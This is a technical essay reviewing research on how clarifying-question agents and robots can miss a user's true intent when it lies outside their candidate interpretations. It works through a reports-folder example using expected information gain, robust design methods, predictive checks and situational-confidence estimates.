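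In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) accept that "closest" depends on the purpose. They replace the likelihood with a loss function, which lets the analyst decide what kinds of misfit matter. Their method handles outliers and wrong assumptions about noise better than the standard one. It's hard to see how an agent could use this to protect the user's interests here, because it would already have to know that the user wants client names out of the reports to write a loss function that penalises leaving them in.

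### Early commitment in language models

Most chat assistants don't keep an explicit list of interpretations, so the argument about normalisation doesn't apply to them directly, but they can still settle on an interpretation too soon. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks when a model's probabilities settle on an answer, before the model states it, and finds that models can settle early on a wrong one.

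*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and school mathematics. A simulated user gave the main goal in the first message and then revealed at most one further piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in a single message.

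Premature answers seem to be part of the cause. On the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when the model first attempted a full solution in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so differences between the problems may account for some of that gap.

In a smaller test that better isolates the effect of the earlier conversation, Laban and colleagues added a last message that restated every piece, which raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6. The model averaged 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. It had all the facts in one message either way, so the remaining 14-point gap appears to come from what it had already said and read. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that errors in a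 model's past replies can carry over into later ones and that quality often holds up when the system replaces those replies with one-sentence summaries.

Very little of the 39% can be due to a missing interpretation in the strict sense, because by the end of each full conversation the simulated user has said everything the model needs. The early turns are similar, though, because a model that writes a complete program from a one-line request has to invent the details, and it may then work only from that version.

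Newer models have shown the same weakness. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran four of the tasks with the pieces in a natural order. GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90 to 48.5, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7 to 60.8. The paper attributes the drop to a mismatch between users and models. The simulated users don't object to wrong assumptions, and the models often take the next fragment as approval. The paper also argues that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap alone, because the conversation lacks the necessary information.

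Their own remedy casts doubt on that last claim. They had a language model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using general rules drawn from a few examples, and GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6. The rewriter must have found the facts of the task in the conversation. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, closed most of the gap with training alone. They trained small models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to answer in a piecemeal conversation as they would answer the full request, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Developers therefore seem able to fix this fault, but the fix depends on the user eventually stating the missing detail. In the reports folder conversation, the user only answers two yes/no questions, and client names never come up.

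Even an explicit correction may not fully displace an early interpretation. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting, the user explains that it is an engineering postmortem, and the revised memo still reads like a board paper. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, giving the same information in different orders. Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first. Flash succeeded on 45.7% and 55.4%, respectively.

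In a small follow-up test, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the old reading. Having it keep a written record of its one current interpretation made those traces more common. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the grading, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, the correct reading is plausible from the start, so they are measuring a failure to drop the wrong reading rather than a failure to think of the right one.

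The assistant in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) is closer to the folder example because it keeps an explicit set of candidates and removes some after each answer. If it misreads an answer and removes the true target, every later proposal is wrong. Their method, Loci, starts when the user rejects a proposal. For each remaining candidate, it identifies which earlier updates would have to be mistaken if that candidate were the target, and adds up the probabilities. In guessing games run by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, recovery took 41.1% fewer additional interactions with Loci than when the model chose which of its updates to check.

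In the reports folder example, the same calculation casts doubt on an answer the agent understood correctly. The user rejects the renamed files, which leaves A, B and C as possible targets. With equal priors and equal trust in both answers, each has a probability of 1/3. A and B conflict with the user's "no" about deletion, so the method gives a probability of 2/3 that the agent misinterpreted that answer and 1/3 that it misinterpreted the one about folders, although it understood both. If the agent checks with the user, the user confirms both answers and no candidate interpretation remains. If it drops the answer about deletion without checking, A and B become candidates again, and it may offer to delete reports that the user has already said to keep. Morosini and colleagues assume that the target is in the starting set, and they excluded cases where it was not from their test on booking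 dialogues because recovery would have been impossible.

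## Why the highest-scoring questions can miss the point

The agent that renamed the reports followed its rule and asked the question with the highest EIG at each turn. A human assistant might have asked, "Will anyone outside the company see these reports?" The user, who wants client names removed before sharing the files (F), would have said yes, and the assistant would have started to think about what was in them. The agent never asked this question because it calculated that its EIG was zero.

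### A useful question that scores zero

Suppose the answer model gives this question a 0.3 probability of a yes under all four readings. Someone who wants duplicates deleted is then as likely to be sharing the folder as someone who wants the files renamed. Both terms of the EIG are 0.88 bits here, so they cancel and the score is exactly zero, as it was for "Is this folder important to you?" Bayes' rule gives the same result. After a yes, each reading still has a probability of 1/4 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1/4.

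"Should anything inside the documents change?" also scores zero, because all four readings predict a no. A yes would be strong evidence against the whole list, but it would count equally against each reading, so their relative probabilities would stay the same.

A third way of writing EIG makes the general point:

EIG(q) = Σ P(r) KL(P(y | q, r) ‖ P(y | q)), summed over the readings.

Each divergence measures how far one reading's predicted answers are from the list's average prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. A question therefore scores zero exactly when every reading with a positive probability predicts the same answers, and it scores highly when the readings disagree. F has no term in the sum, so a question's ability to separate F from all four listed readings does not raise its score.

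Other scoring rules also depend on a model. The survey *Optimal experimental design* explains that a designer has to specify a statistical model before formulating any of the usual criteria, because the model predicts what each experiment would produce.

The same thing happens when a researcher fits a straight line to data. Measurements at the two ends of the range give the most precise estimate of the slope if the relationship is straight, but they can't show whether it bends in between. *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated designs of 40 measurements. The test for curvature was based on how far the data fell from the fitted line, and had a 5% false-alarm rate. When all 40 measurements were at the end points, it detected curvature only 5% of the time, however strong the curvature was. With four measurements at the centre, it detected even a mild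 curve 68% of the time. Like a measurement at the centre, the question about people outside the company adds little if the model is right but can show that the model is wrong.

### Predicted gain and gain towards the truth

EIG predicts how far the agent's beliefs will move, which is different from how much closer they will get to the truth. Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, separate the two. Their expected generalised information gain (EGIG) judges an update from the viewpoint of a better model than the one that produced it. If the true intent r* is known, the gain from a single answer becomes

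log₂ [P(r* | q, y) / P(r*)].

This is positive when the answer raises the probability of the true intent and negative when it lowers it.

A user who wants the duplicates gone (A) may not count the recycle bin as deletion, and so may truthfully answer no to the deletion question. With the 0.9 answer model, the entropy then falls by the predicted 0.53 bits, so the question has worked by the agent's own measure. But the probability of A has dropped from 0.25 to 0.05, so the gain towards the truth is log₂ 0.2, or −2.32 bits.

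The formula gives 0/0 for F, because no answer can change a probability of zero. EGIG can't score progress towards a missing intent, since it assumes the better model and the agent's model describe the same set of unknowns.

Abdulsamad and colleagues compared claimed and real learning in 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems: fitting a straight line when extreme errors were more common than the model assumed, and comparing two groups whose results varied more than the model assumed. The standard measure gave larger information gains than their more cautious one, but the standard posterior's ranges contained the true values much less often than they should have. A high reported gain can therefore be a sign that the model is wrong.

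### When free information does harm

I. J. Good, who also published the missing-mass estimate, proved the well-known result that an agent should always accept free information in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Let U(a, r) be the value of taking action a when the user wants r. Good's result says that

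Σ P(y | q) maxₐ Σ P(r | q, y) U(a, r) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(r) U(a, r).

The left side is the expected value of hearing the answer and then choosing the best action. The right side is the expected value of choosing now. Whatever the answer is, the agent can still take the action it would have taken without asking, so choosing the best action for each answer can't do worse on average. It does better if some answer would change the choice.

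The theorem requires that getting the information uses no resources, that asking does not change the situation, and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected utility. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion clearly false when stated without restrictions, and examines what the proof assumes. When the user's intent is missing from the agent's candidates, the important condition is that both sides of the inequality use the agent's own probabilities, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent will expect to benefit from asking, whether or not it actually does.

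Suppose an agent scores 10 points for carrying out the right reading, −6 for carrying out a wrong one, and 0 for handing the task back to the user. Asking questions doesn't affect the score. With four equally likely readings, acting at once has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 6 = −2, so without questions the agent would hand the task back. But two questions will identify the right reading if it is on the list, so the agent expects to score 10 by asking them. If the user wants F, which is not on the list, the two truthful answers lead the agent to rename the files and score −6, when it would have scored 0 without asking.

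Asking can still be a good policy over many users. If the list contains the true intent for a share p of users and the rest get a wrong action, the average score after asking is 10p − 6(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.375. If a wrong action loses 40 points, as it might when the agent deletes something it can't restore, p has to be above 0.8. In the database tests by Yin and colleagues, a prompted model recovered about 70% of the annotated readings. At that rate and with that penalty, the agent would score higher on average by handing the task back than by asking its two questions and acting.

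Economists have studied the same failure. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis (2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent who is unaware of some events, even if the agent has correct probabilities for the events it knows about and understands its actions and their payoffs. The harm arises when the agent misreads what changes in its own awareness reveal. The agent with the fixed list makes a simpler error, since it never becomes aware of anything new, but in both cases correct probabilities over the known possibilities do not guarantee that information helps.

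### Learners who keep testing the wrong theories

A learner can gather evidence forever without finding out that all its theories are false. In *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) prove this for an agent that chooses between actions, observes noisy payoffs and assigns zero probability to the truth. In their main example, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price and considers two theories of demand. The table gives the average profit at each price, relative to a baseline.

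| Price | If the "low price is best" theory is true | If the "high price is best" theory is true | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes a high price is best charges it and earns −1.3. The seller expected 1, while the rival theory predicted −3. Because −1.3 is closer to −3, the seller shifts towards the rival theory and eventually tries the low price. The profit is again −1.3, which now favours the high-price theory.

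The middle price is the best one, and trying it would end this cycle because its real profit of −0.3 doesn't fit either theory. But both theories predict a profit of 0 there, so the seller expects to learn nothing from trying it, just as the agent expects to learn nothing from asking who will see the reports.

Fudenberg and colleagues show that the seller's behavior depends on patience. A seller whose discount rate is above 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in profits, eventually settles on the middle price and considers the two theories equally likely. A more patient seller values information more because it cares more about future profits. This seller never chooses the middle price, switches between the other two forever, and earns 1 point less per unit of time than the impatient seller eventually does. Enough patience normally leads a learner with a correct model to the best action, but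 here the desire to learn keeps the seller from choosing it.

Even when a learner's behaviour settles down, its beliefs may be wrong. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that behaviour can settle only at an equilibrium where the learner's action is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that best fit the data the action produces. A clarifying agent could similarly settle on a wrong reading because its questions only elicit answers that the reading explains well.

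People can also miss evidence that is already in front of them. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) models a person who attends only to data that seem relevant under their current beliefs. One example is a patient who wonders how well a cold medicine works but is sure that colds rarely clear up quickly without it. The patient keeps track of recovery times with the medicine and ignores the others. If untreated colds clear up just as fast, the patient never finds out. In this model, anyone who paid full attention would eventually discover any mistake that the data could reveal.

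The model also predicts that ignoring a relevant factor is a more lasting mistake than making too many distinctions, because a person has no reason to collect data about a factor they ignore. Someone who makes too many distinctions does collect the data that show which distinctions don't matter. If the same holds for an agent, it should recover more easily from a list of interpretations that treats two kinds of duplicate as separate readings than from one with nothing about the documents' contents.

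Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues add that someone who delegates answering a fixed set of questions may never notice that the questions are the wrong ones. A person doing the whole job might discover the problem by accident, which the researchers call incidental learning. An agent that reduces each reply to yes or no loses that chance. If the user writes "No, the client needs all of them", the agent records only that the user refused the deletion and discards the mention of a client.

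### Designs that guard against a wrong model

Researchers in experimental design have proposed several ways to make expected information gain (EIG) less fragile. To handle a missing intent, a method must give some weight to F, or at least give a positive score to a question that could reveal it.

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) addresses errors in the prior. It illustrates the problem with two blood tests. One almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive half the time. The other is wrong 18.4% of the time in each direction. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests are expected to provide about 0.3 bits of information. If the real chance is a little lower, the second test provides more, and if it is a little higher, the first does. The first test's expected information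 depends more on the prior, so a cautious doctor would choose the second.

Their method, robust EIG, scores each experiment under the least favourable prior within a chosen distance of the original. In the reports folder example, the folder question gives 2 bits if the user wants C and 0.42 bits otherwise, which averages to 0.81 bits under the original prior. A less favourable prior puts less weight on C, so the robust score falls towards 0.42. The deletion question gives 1 bit under every reading, so its score stays the same.

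In a test on a standard model of consumer preferences, Go and Isaac changed the prior by a divergence of 0.2. The robust score stayed below the expected information gain (EIG) under both the old and new priors, as a worst-case estimate should. The experiment with the highest robust score was different from the one with the highest ordinary EIG.

But the method does not help with F. It measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the new prior gives any probability to something the old prior ruled out. The new prior therefore cannot give F even a probability of 0.001, however large the permitted distance. The method also treats the answer model as certain. The robust score can never exceed the ordinary EIG, so the question about people outside the company still scores zero. Go and Isaac also describe an optimistic version that uses the most favourable nearby prior,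 but it gives zero too, because the question is worth nothing under each of the four readings, however they are weighted.

In the maximin method of Abdulsamad and colleagues, an imagined adversary can alter both the prior and the answer model. In their two-group comparison with 100 participants, the standard design split them 41 to 59, and its estimates had a typical error of 0.106. With the likelihood raised to the power 0.147, the robust design put all 100 in the same group, and the error fell to 0.071. In the straight-line problem, the error of the best design fell only from 0.257 to 0.247.

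This adversary has more freedom than Go and Isaac's, but it too must stay within a finite divergence of the original model, so it can't introduce F either. The robust score equals EIG when the power is 1 and falls towards zero as the power does, so a question with zero EIG still scores zero when the power is lowered.

The loss-based method of Barlas and colleagues multiplies each reading's weight by exp(−ω × loss), where ω sets how much the data count. They tested it on four problems, with 5 to 30 experiments per run. When outliers corrupted the data, it predicted better than standard design in a drug-dosing problem, where the chance of an outlier was 50%, and in a search for two hidden signal sources. But in the drug problem it learned more slowly than standard design when the model was right, and in the signal search standard design still worked well with a small error in the assumed noise.

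The update multiplies the old weight, so F's weight stays at zero under any loss function. The losses that Barlas and colleagues test depend on what each reading predicts. Since A to D make the same prediction about people outside the company, they incur the same loss whatever the user says, and the question again scores zero. Similarly, in their straight-line problem, most of the methods they compared chose measurements at the extremes of the range, where curvature doesn't show.

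These three methods help with some related problems, such as a true intent with too little weight or an overconfident answer model. None of them can help when the true intent is missing, because they only reweight the interpretations the agent already has.

### Designs that look for a wrong model

Catanach and Das also propose a criterion with a different aim, which is to find out whether the model is wrong. Expected discriminatory information (EDI) compares the answers that the agent's model M predicts with those that a rival model M* predicts:

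EDI(q) = KL(P(y | q, M*) ‖ P(y | q, M)).

The two models only have to make predictions about the same answers. Their hypotheses can be entirely different, so M* can contain a reading that M lacks. In the table, M is the list A to D and M* is F alone. When a reading clearly predicts an answer, the agent gives that answer a probability of 0.9.

| Question | Chance of yes, averaged over A to D | Chance of yes under F | EIG | EDI |
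|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should any files be deleted?" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.41 bits | 0.17 bits |
| "Will anyone outside the company see these reports?" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.15 bits |
| "Should anything inside the documents change?" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.54 bits |

The two questions that were worthless by EIG are now the best. The deletion question has some value at first because F predicts "no" more firmly than the list does. But after a few answers the agent is nearly sure of D, which predicts the same replies about deletion and folders as F does, so those two questions no longer help distinguish F from the list. Catanach and Das derive the same pattern for systems observed over time. Evidence against the wrong model grows in proportion to the number of observations, unless the two models come to predict the same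 data, in which case the total stays finite.

One example applies EDI to a weight on a spring. The engineer's model has one weight, but the real system has a second, hidden one. A sensor can measure the first weight's position, its velocity or a mixture of the two. EIG is highest when the sensor measures only velocity, but a mixed sensor is better at revealing the second weight. Another example adds a sensor to a simplified model of an F-16 aircraft whose equations of motion are slightly wrong. The EGIG's sensitivity to those errors varied about fourfold between sensor designs, while the EIG varied much less. An engineer could therefore greatly reduce that sensitivity by accepting slightly less expected information.

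The drawback of EDI is that someone has to write down the rival. When Catanach and Das design the sensor, they average over a range of values for the hidden spring's stiffness, which they don't know, but they know to look for a second weight. Barlas and colleagues class this approach as M-closed for that reason. An agent that could write down F as a rival could have put it on its list of candidate interpretations.

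A vague rival still helps the agent choose a question. If M* gives even odds to every yes/no question, "Should anything inside the documents change?" again ranks first, at 0.74 bits, because the listed readings predict its answer most confidently. But this method can also favor irrelevant questions, since every listed reading predicts a firm no to endless questions, most of which have nothing to do with the request.

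### What poor questions cost the user

Good's theorem assumes that getting information takes no effort, but a user has to read and answer each question. The person who wants client names removed answers two irrelevant questions, about deletion and folders, and then gets the wrong result. An agent that asks more questions to test its list of interpretations may spare that user the wrong result but bother others, such as someone who only wants duplicates deleted and has little reason to care who else will see the reports.

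Studies of search systems suggest that irrelevant questions do harm. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people looked for products by answering a system's questions. Most kept answering until they reached the product, but some gave up because they were tired or because the questions were irrelevant. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) varied the quality of the questions that people saw while searching for information. Good questions improved people's results and satisfaction, but poor and middling ones did enough harm that asking nothing could be better.

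Both studies concern search, where a person can ignore a bad question and keep looking through the results. Someone who has given a task to an agent may not see the effect of a bad question until the agent has changed files.

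## Noticing from the answers that no listed interpretation fits

Before it asks anything more, an agent can check whether its list led it to expect the answers it has already heard. Bayes' rule skips this check, because when it divides by P(y | q) it discards the probability that the list as a whole gave to the answer. Surprise puts that number to use:

surprise = −log₂ P(y | q).

An answer with a predicted probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/100 carries 6.6 bits. High surprise isn't suspicious in itself, because if a user could reply in a thousand equally likely ways, every reply would carry about 10 bits. The agent therefore has to compare the answer's surprise with the average it expected, which is the entropy of the answer, H(Y | q).

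### Predictive checks

Statisticians call this kind of comparison a predictive check. George Box's *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a model into a posterior, used for estimation, and a predictive part, used to criticize the model. The analyst calculates how often the model would produce data at least as improbable as the real data. A very small proportion, or p-value, casts doubt on the model. Box's *Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982) adds that Bayesian inference solves the problem of estimation but can't do the most essential part of criticism, because its conclusions are conditional on the model.

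A check for surprising answers can depend on whether the agent predicts them from its beliefs before or after hearing them. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) compares Box's version, which predicts from the prior, with one that predicts from the posterior. After the user truthfully answers no to questions about deletion and folders, the agent with readings A to D (delete duplicates, delete old reports, sort by year, rename) is wrongly certain of D. Under D, both answers would be no with probability 1, so the posterior version does not flag the answers that misled the agent.

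Box's version doesn't detect a problem either. Each "no" had a probability of 1/2 when the agent asked the question, so the two answers carried 2 bits of surprise in total, exactly what the agent expected.

This follows from how the agent picks its questions. A question that splits the list in half can't have a surprising answer. The question "Should anything inside the documents change?" scores zero because a yes has the same probability, 0.1, under every reading. But a yes would carry 3.3 bits of surprise, well above the expected 0.47.

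### A mistake or a missing reading

Suppose the agent states its plan before acting and asks, "Shall I rename the files?" The user, who wants client names removed (F), says no. If the answer model allows no errors, no interpretation on the list remains, because the first two answers eliminated A, B and C, and under D the user would certainly have said yes. The third answer therefore had a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule would have to divide by zero, which shows that the list is incomplete.

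A more cautious agent assumes that 5% of answers are mistaken. The table shows how probable each reading makes the three noes.

| Reading | "No" to deletion | "No" to folders | "No" to renaming | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Each reading explains the conversation only if the user made exactly one mistake. The likelihoods are equal, so each reading's probability returns to 1/4, and the agent concludes that the user made one mistake but can't tell where.

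The third answer is more surprising than the agent expected, at 2.5 bits against 0.7. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes the general form of this test, which updates on part of the data and then checks the rest. But 2.5 bits corresponds to a probability of about 0.17, which is not rare. Checking all three answers together gives a similar result. If the list is complete and 5% of answers are mistaken, patterns at least as improbable as three noes occur about 14% of the time, so a check with the usual 5% threshold would not flag this case. A 15% threshold would catch it, but would also raise a false alarm in about one in seven conversations where the list was complete.

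The agent can also compare its list with the hypothesis that none of the listed readings applies. If that hypothesis is true and the answers are effectively random, any pattern of three yes-or-no answers has a probability of 1/8, or 0.125. That is 2.8 times the probability of 0.045 under the list, which is weak evidence for "none of these". Three more noes to reworded versions of the same questions would raise the ratio to 7.7. How much such a ratio should change the agent's view depends on the probability it assigned to "none of these" beforehand.

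Random answers are a poor substitute for F because they spread their probability over all eight patterns. F predicts three noes with a probability of 0.86, 19 times the highest probability under any listed reading. The agent can make that comparison only if it has already thought of F. *Rejoinder* (2008), a reply in a debate among statisticians, calls model checking a "quick-and-dirty shortcut" that avoids comparing explicit alternatives.

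The result also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. The ratio in favour of random answers is 12.8 at a 1% error rate and 1.5 at 10%. At 20%, three noes are slightly more likely under the listed readings than under random answers. Arnould and colleagues found that softer updates helped their agent in 20 Questions, where the target was always on the list. Here, softer updates let the agent attribute the noes to user error when the right reading is missing from the list.

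Rewording a question helps separate the two explanations, since a user who slipped will probably answer correctly the second time. It doesn't help if the agent and the user mean different things by a word, as with the user who doesn't count moving a file to the recycle bin as deletion. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) defines the model as the prior and the likelihood together, so either one may be at fault when a check fails. For a clarifying agent, the prior is the list of interpretations and their weights, and the likelihood is the answer model.

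Users also change their minds, so answers that were all truthful when given can contradict every interpretation on the list. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, built a test in which simulated users revise what they want without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question touched on the subject. These changes lowered the success of every method they compared.

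Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. Ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. *CriticAL* (2024), a system in which a language model proposes tests of a scientific model, adjusts its p-values for the number of tests. A clarifying agent could do the same by lowering its threshold to 0.5% per answer, which corresponds to 7.6 bits. But with a 5% error rate, every yes/no answer has a probability of at least 0.05 and so carries at most 4.3 bits, which means no single answer could set off the alarm.

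Scientific measurements give a check more information, because they show how far off a prediction is. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the size of this error in an agent that fits equations to experimental data. The agent tests its best current model on new data, all the data so far, or both. If the error exceeds a set threshold, a language model is prompted to propose new equations.

### A robot that estimates whether it understands

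The most detailed experiments on this problem come from robotics. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot's possible objectives include keeping close to the table but not keeping its distance from people. Her push happens to change the arm's height, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues point out that such a robot compares its hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct.

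Their remedy makes the person's apparent accuracy something to infer. Let θ be a possible objective, such as a set of weights on efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. Let C_θ(u) be the cost of a human input u under that objective. The robot assumes that

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / Σ exp(−β C_θ(u′)), summed over the possible inputs u′.

With a large β, the person nearly always chooses a good input for the objective, while at β = 0 every input is equally likely. Most earlier methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues update a joint probability over the objective θ and β, and call β the robot's situational confidence. If some objective explains the input well, probability concentrates on that objective with a high β. If none does, it spreads across all the objectives at low values of β. At β = 0 every objective predicts the input equally well, so the input doesn't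 change the robot's beliefs about the objective. When the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can flag the problem, ask for clarification or ignore the input.

The error rate in the folder conversation can play the same role. Suppose the agent starts with equal odds that 5% or 50% of answers are mistaken. If the user says no, no and then yes to renaming, the probability of the 5% rate rises to 63%. If the user says no all three times, the probability of the 50% rate rises to 73%, and that rate is more likely than the 5% rate under each of the four readings. The readings stay tied at 1/4 each, but the agent no longer treats the conversation as normal.

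In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested the idea first on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 weightings of its three features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

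When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was one of the robot's candidate objectives, the robot became highly confident in the right objective in ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a candidate, the robot's belief spread over all the candidates at the lowest values of β.

Two other cases went less well. In one, the starting position was different, and some of the people who steered away from their own bodies also happened to stay clear of the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. It made the same mistake as the folder agent, because a listed objective explained the behaviour well. Other people in the same test took a shorter route that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did produce low confidence.

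In the last case, the robot's candidates included the correct objective, keeping the cup close to the table, but people lowered the cup gradually, whereas the mathematical ideal was to lower it immediately. The robot could identify the objective only from all twelve demonstrations together, because a single one looked too noisy.

Corrections needed a faster method, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. It compares the actual push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

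β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on human effort. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes down, so the two pushes are almost equal and β̂ is large. Someone who pushes sideways has used far more effort than that change required, so β̂ is small and the person probably wanted something else. In pushes from another twelve people, β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't. The robot also used these labelled pushes to learn how to convert β̂ into a probability that it had interpreted a push correctly.

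In a final study, twelve participants corrected the robot on four tasks, once with β fixed and once with β estimated. In the two tasks where the robot didn't know about the relevant feature, estimating β brought its movement significantly closer to the intended one (p = 0.001). In the two where it did know, estimating β made no detectable difference (p = 0.9991), so the caution did little harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They didn't report that the robot completed the tasks better or understood them better, which makes sense, because low confidence only stops a robot from learning the wrong thing.

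Bobu and colleagues consider their biggest limitation to be that a wrong objective can explain an input fairly well, so the robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise. The problem grows with the variety of objectives the robot can represent, because at least one will fit almost any single input. Ruling them all out then requires a larger and more varied set of inputs. They also acknowledge that low confidence may come from a wrong model of human behaviour rather than an incomplete list of objectives. Both limits apply more strongly to language, because a language model asked for a reason why a user who wants D might have given a particular reply can usually produce one.

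Later robotics work uses the same idea and has the same difficulty. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses the estimate to decide how much a robot should help someone who is steering it and when it should learn a new intent. A very erratic operator pursuing a known intent can still look like someone pursuing a new one. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that people's demonstrations have left unclear, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. These targeted requests recovered people's objectives better than random ones. But the robot can name only features it can already represent, so this helps more when demonstrations provide little evidence than when the robot lacks the relevant concept.

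### Signs of a missing reading in conversation

A robot arm senses only force and movement, but a user can also tell an agent that the options are wrong, and often gives unintentional hints. Each of these signs has a more ordinary explanation than a missing interpretation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradict every reading | No to deletion, folders and renaming | One answer was a mistake |
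| "Neither" | Reply to "Shall I sort them or rename them?" | The user didn't recognise the description |
| A volunteered detail | "No, the client needs all of them" | It is only background |
| A hesitant answer | "I suppose so" | The user hasn't decided |
| A correction after the agent acts | "That's not what I meant" | The reading was right but the agent carried it out badly |

A reply of "neither" is a clearer sign than a plain "no" that the user's intent is not on the list. Suppose only interpretations C and D remain after the deletion question, and the agent now asks whether to sort the files or rename them. If its answer model gives "neither" a 2% chance under both interpretations, that reply carries 5.6 bits of surprise, compared with an expected 1.1 bits. The "no" to the folder question carried 1 bit at the same point in the conversation.

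The agent must also be able to record an answer that fits none of the listed interpretations, which a program that accepts only yes or no can't do. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* includes a prompt that has a model match the user's answer to a listed interpretation, or write a new one if none matches.

Designers of dialogue systems have long treated unexpected replies as a warning. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* discusses DIALOGOS, a system that asks travellers to confirm details such as a departure city. In one exchange, the system asks a yes/no question and the user replies with an affirmative sentence that rejects what the system understood. To interpret the reply, the system must consider both its unexpected form and what the user is trying to do with it.

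Linguists use the term third-position repair for a speaker's correction of a misunderstanding that the other person's response has revealed. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) notes that non-answers and replies that don't fit often prompt repairs, and that people prefer to make them early. An agent that states its plan first lets the user correct it before any files are renamed, rather than after, when the signal is clear but too late. *Repairs in a Block World* (2024) reports that language-processing researchers have largely neglected third-position repair, partly for lack of suitable data.

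### How well language models pick up these signs

Language models rarely point out a mismatch unless asked to look for one. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) collected conversations in which a new request conflicts with an earlier one and the user doesn't mention the conflict. In their example, someone planning a trip with a wife and children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, pointed out such conflicts in 19.8% of cases on average, and the best model did so in 31.7%.

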